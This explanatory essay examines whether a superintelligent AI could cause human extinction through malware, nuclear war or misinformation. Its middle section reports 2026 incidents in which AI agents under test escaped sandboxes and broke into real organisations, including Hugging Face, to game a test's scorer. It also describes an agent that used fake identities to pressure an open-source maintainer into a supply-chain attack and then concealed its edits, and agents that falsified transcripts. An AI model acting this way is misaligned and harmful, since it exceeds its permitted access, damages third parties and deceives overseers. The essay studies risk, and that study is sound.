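# Could a superintelligent AI cause human extinction through malware, nuclear weapons or mass misinformation?

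## What the question asks and what an extinction claim must show

The extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility of a very capable AI system killing every human, either on purpose or as a side effect of something else it was doing. Philosophers and computer scientists have written about this risk for more than twenty years. It drew wide public attention in 2023, when the heads of several leading AI companies signed a statement about it, and again in September 2026, when a senior researcher at one of those companies estimated the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade.

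Many of the detailed extinction scenarios depend on an engineered disease, but three others need no laboratory. An AI could use malware (software that enters, damages or takes over computers without permission) to attack the industrial control systems that run power stations, grids and waterworks. It could cause a nuclear war by interfering with nuclear command and control (the sensors, communications, people and procedures by which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds a launch) or by deceiving the leaders who give the order. Or it could mislead people on such a scale that they ruin themselves or one another. Misinformation is false information of any kind, including disinformation, which somebody spreads in order to deceive.

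An extinction claim has to cover the death of every person, including the last survivors. It is fairly easy to imagine how malware, nuclear weapons or mass misinformation might each kill a lot of people, but much harder to see how any of them would kill everyone.

### Extinction, catastrophe and "doom"

Extinction is the death of every human being, or of so many that the survivors cannot sustain the species. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments where people live, and that human efforts to understand and respond to the threat would also have to fail.

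A global catastrophe kills or ruins people on a world scale but leaves survivors who can recover. It has no agreed threshold. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one proposal of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, and another of a tenth of the world's population, or about 820 million people today. The second death toll is about 80 times the first, but it would still leave nine in ten people alive.

An existential catastrophe, in the definition that most writers take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, can be extinction or any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future, such as a collapse with no recovery or lasting subjection to a machine. *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes outcomes that some researchers fear in which people lose that future but stay alive. In one, people gradually cede control to machines, and in another, AI systems keep people roughly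 as people keep pets.

The difference matters when reading probability estimates. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers, and ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of them, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to advanced AI causing human extinction or an equally bad outcome. A respondent who feared that humanity would be permanently subjugated but thought extinction nearly impossible could have given the same answer as one who expected everyone to die. The term "p(doom)", insiders' shorthand for a best guess at the probability of an AI disaster, is ambiguous in the same way. Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), noted that some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

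A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, including hacking, planning and persuasion. It would be more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that roughly matches people across all abilities. Misalignment is an AI's pursuit of aims that its makers did not intend, and it requires no malice. In Bostrom's best-known illustration, which Ortutay and Chan of the Associated Press retell in the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible turns the whole Earth into paper-clip factories. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, stop or overrule an AI. It differs from misuse, in which the AI does what a murderous person tells it to do.

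People tend to swap the words "possible", "plausible" and "probable" for one another partway through an argument. An outcome is possible if no law of nature or known fact rules it out. It is plausible if somebody can describe every step towards it, using means that exist or that there is good reason to expect. It is probable if it is more likely than not. Extinction by AI might be possible without being plausible. It might also be plausible without being probable, and a plausible route with a 5 percent chance would still deserve a great deal of attention.

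### The chain from the first action to the last survivor

A pathway is a chain of events that leads from an AI's action to mass death, and every link in it can fail. The probability that a pathway ends in extinction is the product of the probabilities of its links:

P(extinction) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B) × P(D | A, B, C)

A means that the AI has a lethal aim or makes a lethal error, B that it gains access to the systems that can do the harm, C that people die on a mass scale, and D that the deaths spread to the people who survived at first. The vertical bar means "given that", so the third factor is the chance of mass death given that the AI has both the aim (or error) and the access.

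With invented numbers, if all four factors are one half, the product is 1 in 16. If the last factor falls to 1 in 1,000 and the other three stay at one half, the product is 1 in 8,000.

It is easy to neglect the "given that" and estimate each link in isolation. Multiplying those estimates will often give too low a probability, because the links tend to succeed or fail together. A system clever enough to get into a well-guarded network is probably clever at other things too. The formula also covers only one pathway, whereas the total risk includes all pathways and combinations of them, even those nobody has thought of.

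In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) divide extinction risks in a similar way. They ask how a risk starts to cause damage, how it grows into a global catastrophe, and how it reaches everyone, and they match a layer of defence to each stage: prevention, response and resilience. The probabilities of the stages multiply, so halving any one of them halves the probability of extinction if the others stay the same. For an AI, it helps to split the first stage in two, because what the system aims to do and what it can gain access to are separate problems with different remedies.

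The product of the first three factors is the probability of a catastrophe. The fourth is the probability that a catastrophe leads to extinction. Showing that an AI could black out a continent or start a war therefore raises the estimate of the earlier factors but not of the fourth. Past epidemics give some idea of how hard extinction is to bring about. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1 and 5 percent of the world's population. Researchers whom ÓhÉigeartaigh cites estimate that the epidemics that followed European colonists killed 90 percent of the indigenous population of the Americas, but descendants of the survivors are alive today.

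Some regions would also give survivors a better chance than others. *No Place to Hide?* (2026) compares how well different parts of the world would withstand nuclear war, large cyberattacks, pandemics and several other hazards. Geographic isolation and self-sufficiency in food are among the features that help most often, and Australia does well against the widest range of hazards. But no place is resilient against all of them, so an attacker who could use several at once might leave no region safe.

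Another reason not to set the last factor at zero based on history alone is that an intelligent adversary might keep searching for survivors, with no deadline, which a virus or a famine does not do. No past disaster shows whether people could survive such a search.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute with a long history of work on nuclear strategy, made the most direct attempt to test each step of the claim. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Vermeer, a physical scientist, later explained the project in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025).

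The team, made up of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, began as sceptics. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, since humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. They then tried to refute it, which would have taken only one sound scenario. A scenario counted only if it ended the species. For the analysis, they assumed that an AI would try to kill everyone, which sets the first factor in the chain to one, and asked only whether it could succeed.

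RAND researchers examined three threats commonly regarded as existential: nuclear war, biological pathogens and climate change. They found no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints and cause extinction through nuclear war. On pathogens, *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (The Sociable, 2025) quotes them as concluding that they could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. The last step was again the difficult one, because the AI would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves once they saw what was happening.

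The third threat was the strongest challenge to the team's hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would not cause human extinction, Vermeer wrote, because people would move, to the poles if necessary. But some greenhouse gases are far more powerful than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could leave no habitable place on Earth. The team called this a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of their hypothesis, though they admitted they could not say how AI would be instrumental in causing it. Overall, they judged that extinction would be immensely hard to achieve but that they could not rule it out.

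From the three cases they drew four things that an AI would need:

- the aim of causing extinction;
- control of the key physical systems, such as the means of launching weapons or of manufacturing chemicals;
- the ability to persuade humans to help it, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to carry on without humans to maintain it, because the killing would have to continue after society had begun to collapse.

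The team thought an AI that lacked any one of these would fail. But Vermeer found it plausible that somebody could build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

Of RAND's conditions, the aim of causing extinction is the most open to dispute. Vermeer wrote that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, but the standard worry about misalignment concerns an AI that is indifferent to people. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of a highly capable system that alters the Earth's environment on a large scale for its own purposes and causes human extinction as a by-product. How much this weakens RAND's condition depends on the kind of harm. An AI that kills people because they are in its way has no reason to seek out a fishing village that isn't, so indifference would tend to leave survivors. But an AI that makes the whole planet uninhabitable would kill the villagers too, even without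 targeting them. Malware, war and misinformation look more like the first case, because they do their damage at particular places and times, and somebody or something would have to follow up to kill the survivors.

The fourth condition is an obstacle for any AI that resembles present ones. Data centres need electricity, cooling, spare parts and people to fit them. The RAND researchers, as quoted in The Sociable, expected that once enough people had died in the pathogen scenario, the infrastructure on which AI depends "would almost certainly shut down". A superintelligence with many capable robots might overcome this obstacle, but without them, an AI that attacked the power grid would be attacking its own electricity supply.

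RAND's study does not include malware or misinformation among its three threats. It treats them as conditions, since breaking into computers is one way to gain control of physical systems and deception is how an AI would recruit helpers and stay hidden. The study therefore addresses nuclear war directly, but it did not test whether a cyberattack or misinformation campaign could by itself kill enough people to cause extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory criticized the study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) for leaving out what an AI could do after humans had lost control.

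### How few survivors are enough

Vermeer's arithmetic shows that even a catastrophe that kills almost everyone may not cause extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of the world's 8.2 billion people would be worse than any plague on record, but about 820,000 people would survive. That is roughly 100 or more times the few thousand people Vermeer estimated would be needed to revive the species.

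| Share of humanity killed | People left, out of 8.2 billion |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 820 million |
| 99 percent | 82 million |
| 99.99 percent | 820,000 |
| 99.9999 percent | 8,200 |
| 99.99999 percent | 820 |

Each additional nine in the percentage killed divides the number of survivors by ten, and an extinction claim must show a death toll in the last two rows. An event that killed half the world would be by far the worst thing that has ever happened, but its death toll would be below the first row.

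The sum is rough, and it could overstate or understate the chance of recovery. If the 820,000 were spread evenly, a city of a million would hold a hundred of them and most villages none, so the survivors would have to find food and then one another. Vermeer and his colleagues also warned that a small remnant would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so a population large enough to recover might still die out. On the other hand, deaths in a real catastrophe are never even. A disease that kills 99.99 percent of the people it infects kills a smaller share of humanity if some people never catch it. Those who escape are likely to live together, on an island or in a remote valley, as a recovering population needs to.

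### Where the pathways come from, and the dispute of September 2026

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to shape the current idea that a machine could become dangerous through computers and conversation alone. It lists the abilities that could give an AI a decisive advantage over humanity, including hacking and social manipulation. An AI that excelled at hacking could escape confinement, steal money and computing power, and seize infrastructure. One that excelled at manipulation could talk its keepers into releasing it and persuade governments to act on its behalf. Bostrom treats these abilities mainly as ways to gain power, and what the AI then does to people as a later step.

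In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence call to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement does not explain how AI could cause extinction. It mentions nuclear war as a danger of the same scale, not as something an AI might set off.

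The argument intensified on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, a mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first large stage in building a language model. According to *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* (International Business Times, 2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that they believe this. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, but he rated the risk from current models as low. *'AI could kill all humans'* (Financial Express, 2026) makes clear that he was giving his personal view and not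 the company's.

Hubinger's estimate is far higher than the natural risk of extinction. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, calculated that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, based only on the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. Hubinger's ten percent over a decade, spread evenly, is about 1 in 95 a year, nearly 150 times that limit. The limit applies only to natural causes, so it does not refute his estimate, but the size of the gap means he needs strong reasons to support it.

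*Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, a blog post by a software engineer (Gold, 2026), objected to putting any number on the risk. Gold argued that when a senior scientist says "10 percent", the public assumes it is an expert estimate, but nobody has observed an extinction by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Axios quotes Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer whose own figure is 10 to 20 percent, as conceding that such estimates are "just making a wild guess". The objection seems right, and it applies equally to anyone who is sure that the number is zero.

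Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade went further and rejected the scenarios themselves. He knows the malware side of the question well, as a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. He told the Associated Press, in the article that the Los Angeles Times carried, that the arguments "don't really hold water", that they are science fiction, and that they tempt the leading laboratories because they help with recruitment. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, likewise blames the AI industry for imposing the story. This explanation fits Coxon badly. He told Axios, as Mint reported in *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* (2026), that he had left after four months, before any of his shares in Anthropic vested. Even if the arguments do help companies recruit, they could still be true.

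The charge of science fiction is stronger when it concerns the missing steps. Coxon himself wrote that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios", and a claim without specific steps is possible but not yet plausible. People who share his fear often reply that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without being able to predict a single move. The comparison works for the earlier links, where an AI would be competing with human defenders and skill would matter. It is weaker at the last link, because checkmate is known to exist in chess, while it is disputed whether computers, warheads or lies offer any way to kill all eight billion people, scattered as they are. If no such way exists, greater skill would not help an AI find one.

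RAND's finding and Hubinger's estimate are compatible. Vermeer's team asked whether an AI could use three known threats to cause human extinction, and did not assign a probability. Hubinger was guessing the total probability across all pathways, for future systems much more capable than today's, and his guess allows for methods that nobody has described. There is little disagreement about the present. Coxon told CNN, according to International Business Times, that there is no risk of extinction right now, and that the worst current models can do is perhaps to hack into something and cause a lot of damage to infrastructure.

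## What AI systems have done against computer networks

By the time Coxon resigned, AI agents had already broken into at least four real organisations. An agent is an AI model running in a loop, so it can issue commands, see the results and continue without a person approving each step. All the break-ins happened while companies were testing how well their models could hack, and the testers did not intend any of them. These incidents are evidence about whether an AI could get into systems it has no permission to enter, which is the second link in the chain from the AI's first action to human extinction.

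### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion into a network usually has five stages. The attacker finds a flaw, such as a programming mistake, a weak password or an employee who is easy to fool, and uses it to get into one machine. The attacker then spreads to other machines, often with passwords and digital keys taken from the first. Throughout, the attacker has to stay hidden from the staff and software that watch the network. Finally, the attacker may copy data, change it or shut the system down.

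In 2026, AI agents found flaws in real networks, broke in and spread without human direction. They were worse at staying hidden, and once inside they mostly copied data. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the operator's speed and autonomy as new, but not its techniques. Speed and autonomy matter a great deal because a human team can follow only a few leads at once and has to sleep, whereas several hundred agents can try many routes in parallel and share what they find.

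### What the tests have measured

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked their hacking skills since 2023. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden data. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level challenge. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed 73 percent of the expert-level challenges, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

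Each challenge tests a skill in isolation, but a real attack combines dozens of steps. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to complete takeover, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps across them. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts.

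Ten attempts is a small sample, so some of the rise from three to six could be luck. But even a success rate of three in ten would be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If the attempts were independent, ten of them would produce at least one success about 97 percent of the time. This assumes that failed attempts have no consequences, as in the simulation. On a real network, one might alert the defenders and make the next attempt harder.

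AISI also estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80 percent reliability. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened this to 4.7 months. The first rate means slightly less than threefold growth in a year, and the second almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have since exceeded both trends.

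AISI warns that the trend is not guaranteed to hold and that the measurements are rough. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so they can't show where it would start to fail. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), which makes models look weaker than they are. It allowed up to 100 million in the 32-step simulation, and results were still improving at that limit.

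These abilities soon spread beyond the leading companies. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the maker's filters. AISI found that one such model was 4 to 7 months behind the leading models at hacking, while open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind.

In its own pre-release assessments, OpenAI first treated a model as "High" capability in cybersecurity in February 2026. It says that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, needed stronger protections against cyber abuse and unauthorised actions before release. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, describes tests of the model against current off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra did much better than its predecessor on the easy, medium and hard challenges, but it solved none of those that Irregular classes as "Elite".

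### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have had no route to the internet. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and that some of them were impossible.

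Agents that were stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score. They found that the internal service from which they installed software also let them leave messages for one another. Two investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, went to OpenAI to investigate. They counted about 1,200 agents on the improvised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

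The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the software service. They then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and used them along with flaws in the company's own systems. They ran commands on 41 of the "workers" that process its datasets. Less than 13 hours after first running commands on a worker, they had administrator-level access to several clusters of computers. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

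The damage was small by comparison. According to Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the customer content that the agents reached consisted of five datasets, all apparently connected with the test. The post also raises the question of how the attack differs from the Morris worm, a self-spreading program that got out of control in 1988. One difference is that the worm could only use methods its author had written into it, while the agents found new ones as they went.

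Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The agents had already worked out how to generate the "flags" that count as proof of success, but they assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions. On either account, the agents were cheating on a test, and neither investigation found that they aimed to harm Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they call often unreliable, so their account of the motive is probably right in outline but could be wrong in places.

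OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack but failed to act on the warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents began leaving one another notes during training in May, and an internal team noticed some of this by the end of the month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the software service. The responders took the service offline, fixed the flaw they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. A day later, agents were exchanging messages again through the replacement service.

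Other parts of the set-up also made trouble likely. OpenAI gave many agents the same credential for the software service, accidentally included impossible tasks and switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. During training, it had unintentionally rewarded the research model for probing the systems around it. OpenAI says that in later experiments its production instructions and software made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. That is reassuring about ordinary customers' use, but people who test dangerous abilities will often want the safeguards off.

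Hugging Face, not OpenAI, stopped the attack. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), an AI-assisted monitoring system flagged the intrusion, and the agents' last action came on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that commercial models refused to help analyse the attack because their filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company used an open-weight model instead.

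OpenAI only started investigating on 19 July, when agents in further test runs gained administrator control in its own cloud systems and set off another alarm. The next day, it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack and began shutting them down. One of the METR report's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last.

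### Three organisations that Claude treated as part of an exercise

The OpenAI incident prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of those runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag challenges in an environment supplied by Irregular, and had been told in their instructions that it was a simulation with no internet access. The machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

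In the first case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of data. In all four, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it continued. Nobody intervened, and Anthropic learned of the attack only from the July review.

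Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package ran on 15 real systems and stayed up for about an hour until the registry's automatic defences removed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used the company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but it then concluded that everything was simulated, partly because the year on the computers was 2026.

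The third model, an internal research version of Claude, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then identified the target as real and stopped on its own. Anthropic thinks this may be a sign that more advanced models behave better, but acknowledges that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

Claude used only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, but neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

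### The maintainer who refused

Other incidents involved attempts to deceive people. In July 2026, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs of a hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions, across 10 runs, that went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2.

The most serious case concerned an open-source project, meaning one whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. An agent tried to slip harmful code into it. The agent researched the people who maintained the project, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When somebody challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the change.

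AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had disabled the classifiers with which companies block dangerous use. The instructions listed the networks that the agents were allowed to attack but, as OpenAI pointed out, did not specify what they were allowed to do on the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible to solve legitimately, but agents broke the rules in some correctly configured runs too.

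AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise live. The misbehaviour began on 25 July, and AISI found it on 28 July, after an agent set off a general security alarm by using Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admits that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on human vigilance. It also does not know how far the agent, in its reasoning, treated the maintainer as a real person.

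An attack like this is called a supply-chain attack, because it reaches its victims through software they trust. AISI later measured how often models attempt such attacks, this time entirely in simulation, and reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra did so more often than earlier OpenAI models, without being asked. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the technical document OpenAI published with Astra also describes independent tests in which the model attempted simulated supply-chain attacks on open-source maintainers and created fake identities.

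OpenAI, by contrast, says its own tests show that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office work. According to OpenAI figures quoted by Socket, a security company, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra 0 percent. Socket criticises the launch announcement for leaving out the independent findings. Both sets of results could be accurate, since a model's behaviour depends heavily on its instructions and surroundings. For the same reason, Astra's score of zero in OpenAI's test does not guarantee how it will behave elsewhere.

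### The distance to a superintelligent attacker

AISI's simulated networks are easier targets than most real ones. They are small and weakly defended, and the model starts with access to the network. No defenders respond to the attack, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it cannot be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The doubling time doesn't show whether it could either, because it is based on the length of the tasks models can complete rather than the strength of the defences they can beat.

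The Hugging Face attack fills part of the gap, since the target was a working company with a security team. The agents got far into its systems, but they relied heavily on exposed credentials, and the defenders removed them within days. An AI trying to kill people on a large scale would have to either go unnoticed in many networks at once, including some that belong to organisations that expect attacks by foreign states, or do all its damage before anybody could respond.

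The agents also made mistakes that a superintelligence presumably would not. One took the correct date as evidence that it was in a simulation, and another set off an alarm by trying to disguise its traffic. Many wrote out their plans in text that investigators could later read. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, but according to OpenAI, none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. A superintelligence would probably hide much better, so the 2026 incidents show the minimum such an attacker could do but give little idea of how much more it could do.

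None of the agents was trying to do as much damage as possible, either. An employee of Hugging Face who worked on its technical report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An AI that was trying to do damage would be more dangerous with the same access.

There is much less evidence about attacks on physical machinery. AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", tests whether a model can carry out a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The first version of Mythos Preview failed after getting stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI learned little about its skill with industrial controls. The newer version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. That is a real advance, but a simulated plant has no heavy equipment that might respond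 unexpectedly and no operators who could take over by hand. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI describe no incident in which an agent took control of physical equipment.

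## From failed computers to mass deaths

A cyberattack can cause mass deaths only if it stops or damages physical equipment, this cuts off something people need to stay alive, and the interruption outlasts their reserves. Since 2010, attacks and accidents have caused large failures in power grids, ports, pipelines and hospitals. These failures give a fair idea of how long each step takes and what slows it down.

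### From the office network to the machinery

An industrial control system works as a loop. Sensors measure voltage, pressure or speed, and small dedicated computers called controllers respond by adjusting breakers, valves or motors. Human operators watch the process on screens and can intervene. Careful companies separate this network from the one their staff use for email, and some plants have no internet connection. An attacker who reaches the control network still has to understand the process, and equipment varies so much that knowledge of one power station may be of little use at another. Many plants also have safety devices, such as relief valves, that work without instructions from a computer.

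Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, is the best-known malware to have got past such barriers. It could change the speed of motors while hiding the change from the operators, and its target was probably Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The control systems there had no internet connection, so somebody would have had to carry the malware in, perhaps unknowingly. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, worked out from inspectors' reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, in late 2009 or early 2010. That was a little over a tenth of the 8,692 installed at the peak. The link to Stuxnet is inferred from the timing and from speeds written into the code, and Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used the equipment the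 malware targeted.

Stuxnet did less damage than its fame suggests. Officials told Albright and colleagues that up to ten percent of these centrifuges could fail in an ordinary year, and the plant's design allowed quick replacement. Its output of enriched uranium rose over the same winter. A later report from the same institute, quoted in the newspaper Iran Times, concluded that Stuxnet had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium. But the report also estimated that Iran had the materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges in all, so losing 1,000 may have hurt. The effect of a destructive attack depends heavily on the stock of spares, and a plant with none left loses capacity with every further attack.

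Five years later, on 23 December 2015, attackers hit three regional electricity companies in Ukraine within half an hour of one another, and about 225,000 customers lost power. The US government blames Russian state hackers, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016, later updated), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the US electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, calls it the first publicly acknowledged cyberattack to cause a power cut and rates its effect on the power system as low.

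Staff restored power by going to the substations, switching them to manual operation and closing the breakers by hand. SANS reported that all service was back within three to six hours. The companies were still operating under constraints two months later, partly because the attackers had damaged some equipment beyond repair. SANS also warned that utilities that rely more on automation than the Ukrainian companies did might not be able to restore large parts of their networks this way.

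SANS and E-ISAC also say that the malware did not cause the outage on its own. The attackers operated the companies' control software themselves, and they may have spent six months or more inside the networks learning how. At the time, this took a well-funded, skilled team, and the scarcity of such teams is one reason attacks on power grids have been rare.

### How failures spread from one service to the next

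A power grid can collapse much faster than people can react, even without an attack. On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all their power. The cascade took about 90 seconds, according to the trade site Digital Substation. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a page by Europe's association of grid operators, ENTSO-E, calls it the most severe blackout on the continent in over 20 years. ENTSO-E's president called it "a perfect storm of multiple factors", Euronews (2026) reported. The association's expert panel found that operators failed to control the voltage and that generators disconnected, which pushed the voltage higher and made more generators disconnect.

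Portugal's grid was fully working again by 00:22 that night, less than 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain's by 04:00, less than 16 hours after it, according to Power Peak Digest, another trade publication. Engineers used power stations that can start without an outside supply, a procedure known as a black start, and then joined the areas these stations had revived. Some of the first attempts failed. The rest of Europe, where the grid was barely affected, also supplied power. For an outage to last weeks, an attacker would have to break equipment or repeatedly disrupt the restart, and also stop neighbouring grids from helping.

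If the power stayed off, the water supply would be among the first services to fail. Pumps and treatment works need electricity. Tanks and water towers would keep the taps running for a while, but people would soon be drinking from rivers as sewage systems failed. Waterborne disease could then kill many more people than the blackout had killed directly. Generators at the waterworks, wells and boiling water would all reduce the toll, but generators and many stoves need fuel, and pipelines and filling stations need electricity to supply it. In 2021, a ransomware attack halted Colonial Pipeline, the largest pipeline system for refined oil products in the United States, for several days.

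Payments could fail even where shops still have food. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York modelled an attack on American banks and found that disabling any one of the five most active banks would affect 38 percent of the payment network on average, according to MBA Newslink's *New York Fed Warns of Financial System ‘Pre-Mortem’ Cyber Risk*. That would be a severe economic shock but would not destroy any food. Shops can take cash or give credit, and governments can ration, so a payment failure would kill people mainly where those substitutes also failed.

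The 2017 malware NotPetya gives the best measurements of how damage travels between companies. Russian military intelligence aimed it at Ukraine, but it spread around the world through the networks of multinational firms. The White House called it "the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history" (Fortune, 2018), and Liberty Street Economics' *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021) cites an estimate of $10 billion in damage. In *Pirates without Borders* (2020), Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva traced the losses along supply chains. Customers of the companies that NotPetya hit lost about $7.3 billion, four times as much as the companies themselves, and the damage fell mostly on customers with few alternative suppliers. But Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on the customers' own customers. Banks helped contain the damage because they were unharmed and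 could lend.

Maersk, which ships around a fifth of the world's containers, had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, which took ten days. The company's chairman said this would normally take six months, according to iTnews' *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection*. Meanwhile, staff handled 80 percent of the usual volume by hand. Maersk was also lucky, because its recovery depended on a single backup in Ghana that escaped the attack when a power cut had already taken it offline, according to SmarterMSP's retelling of the journalist Andy Greenberg's account.

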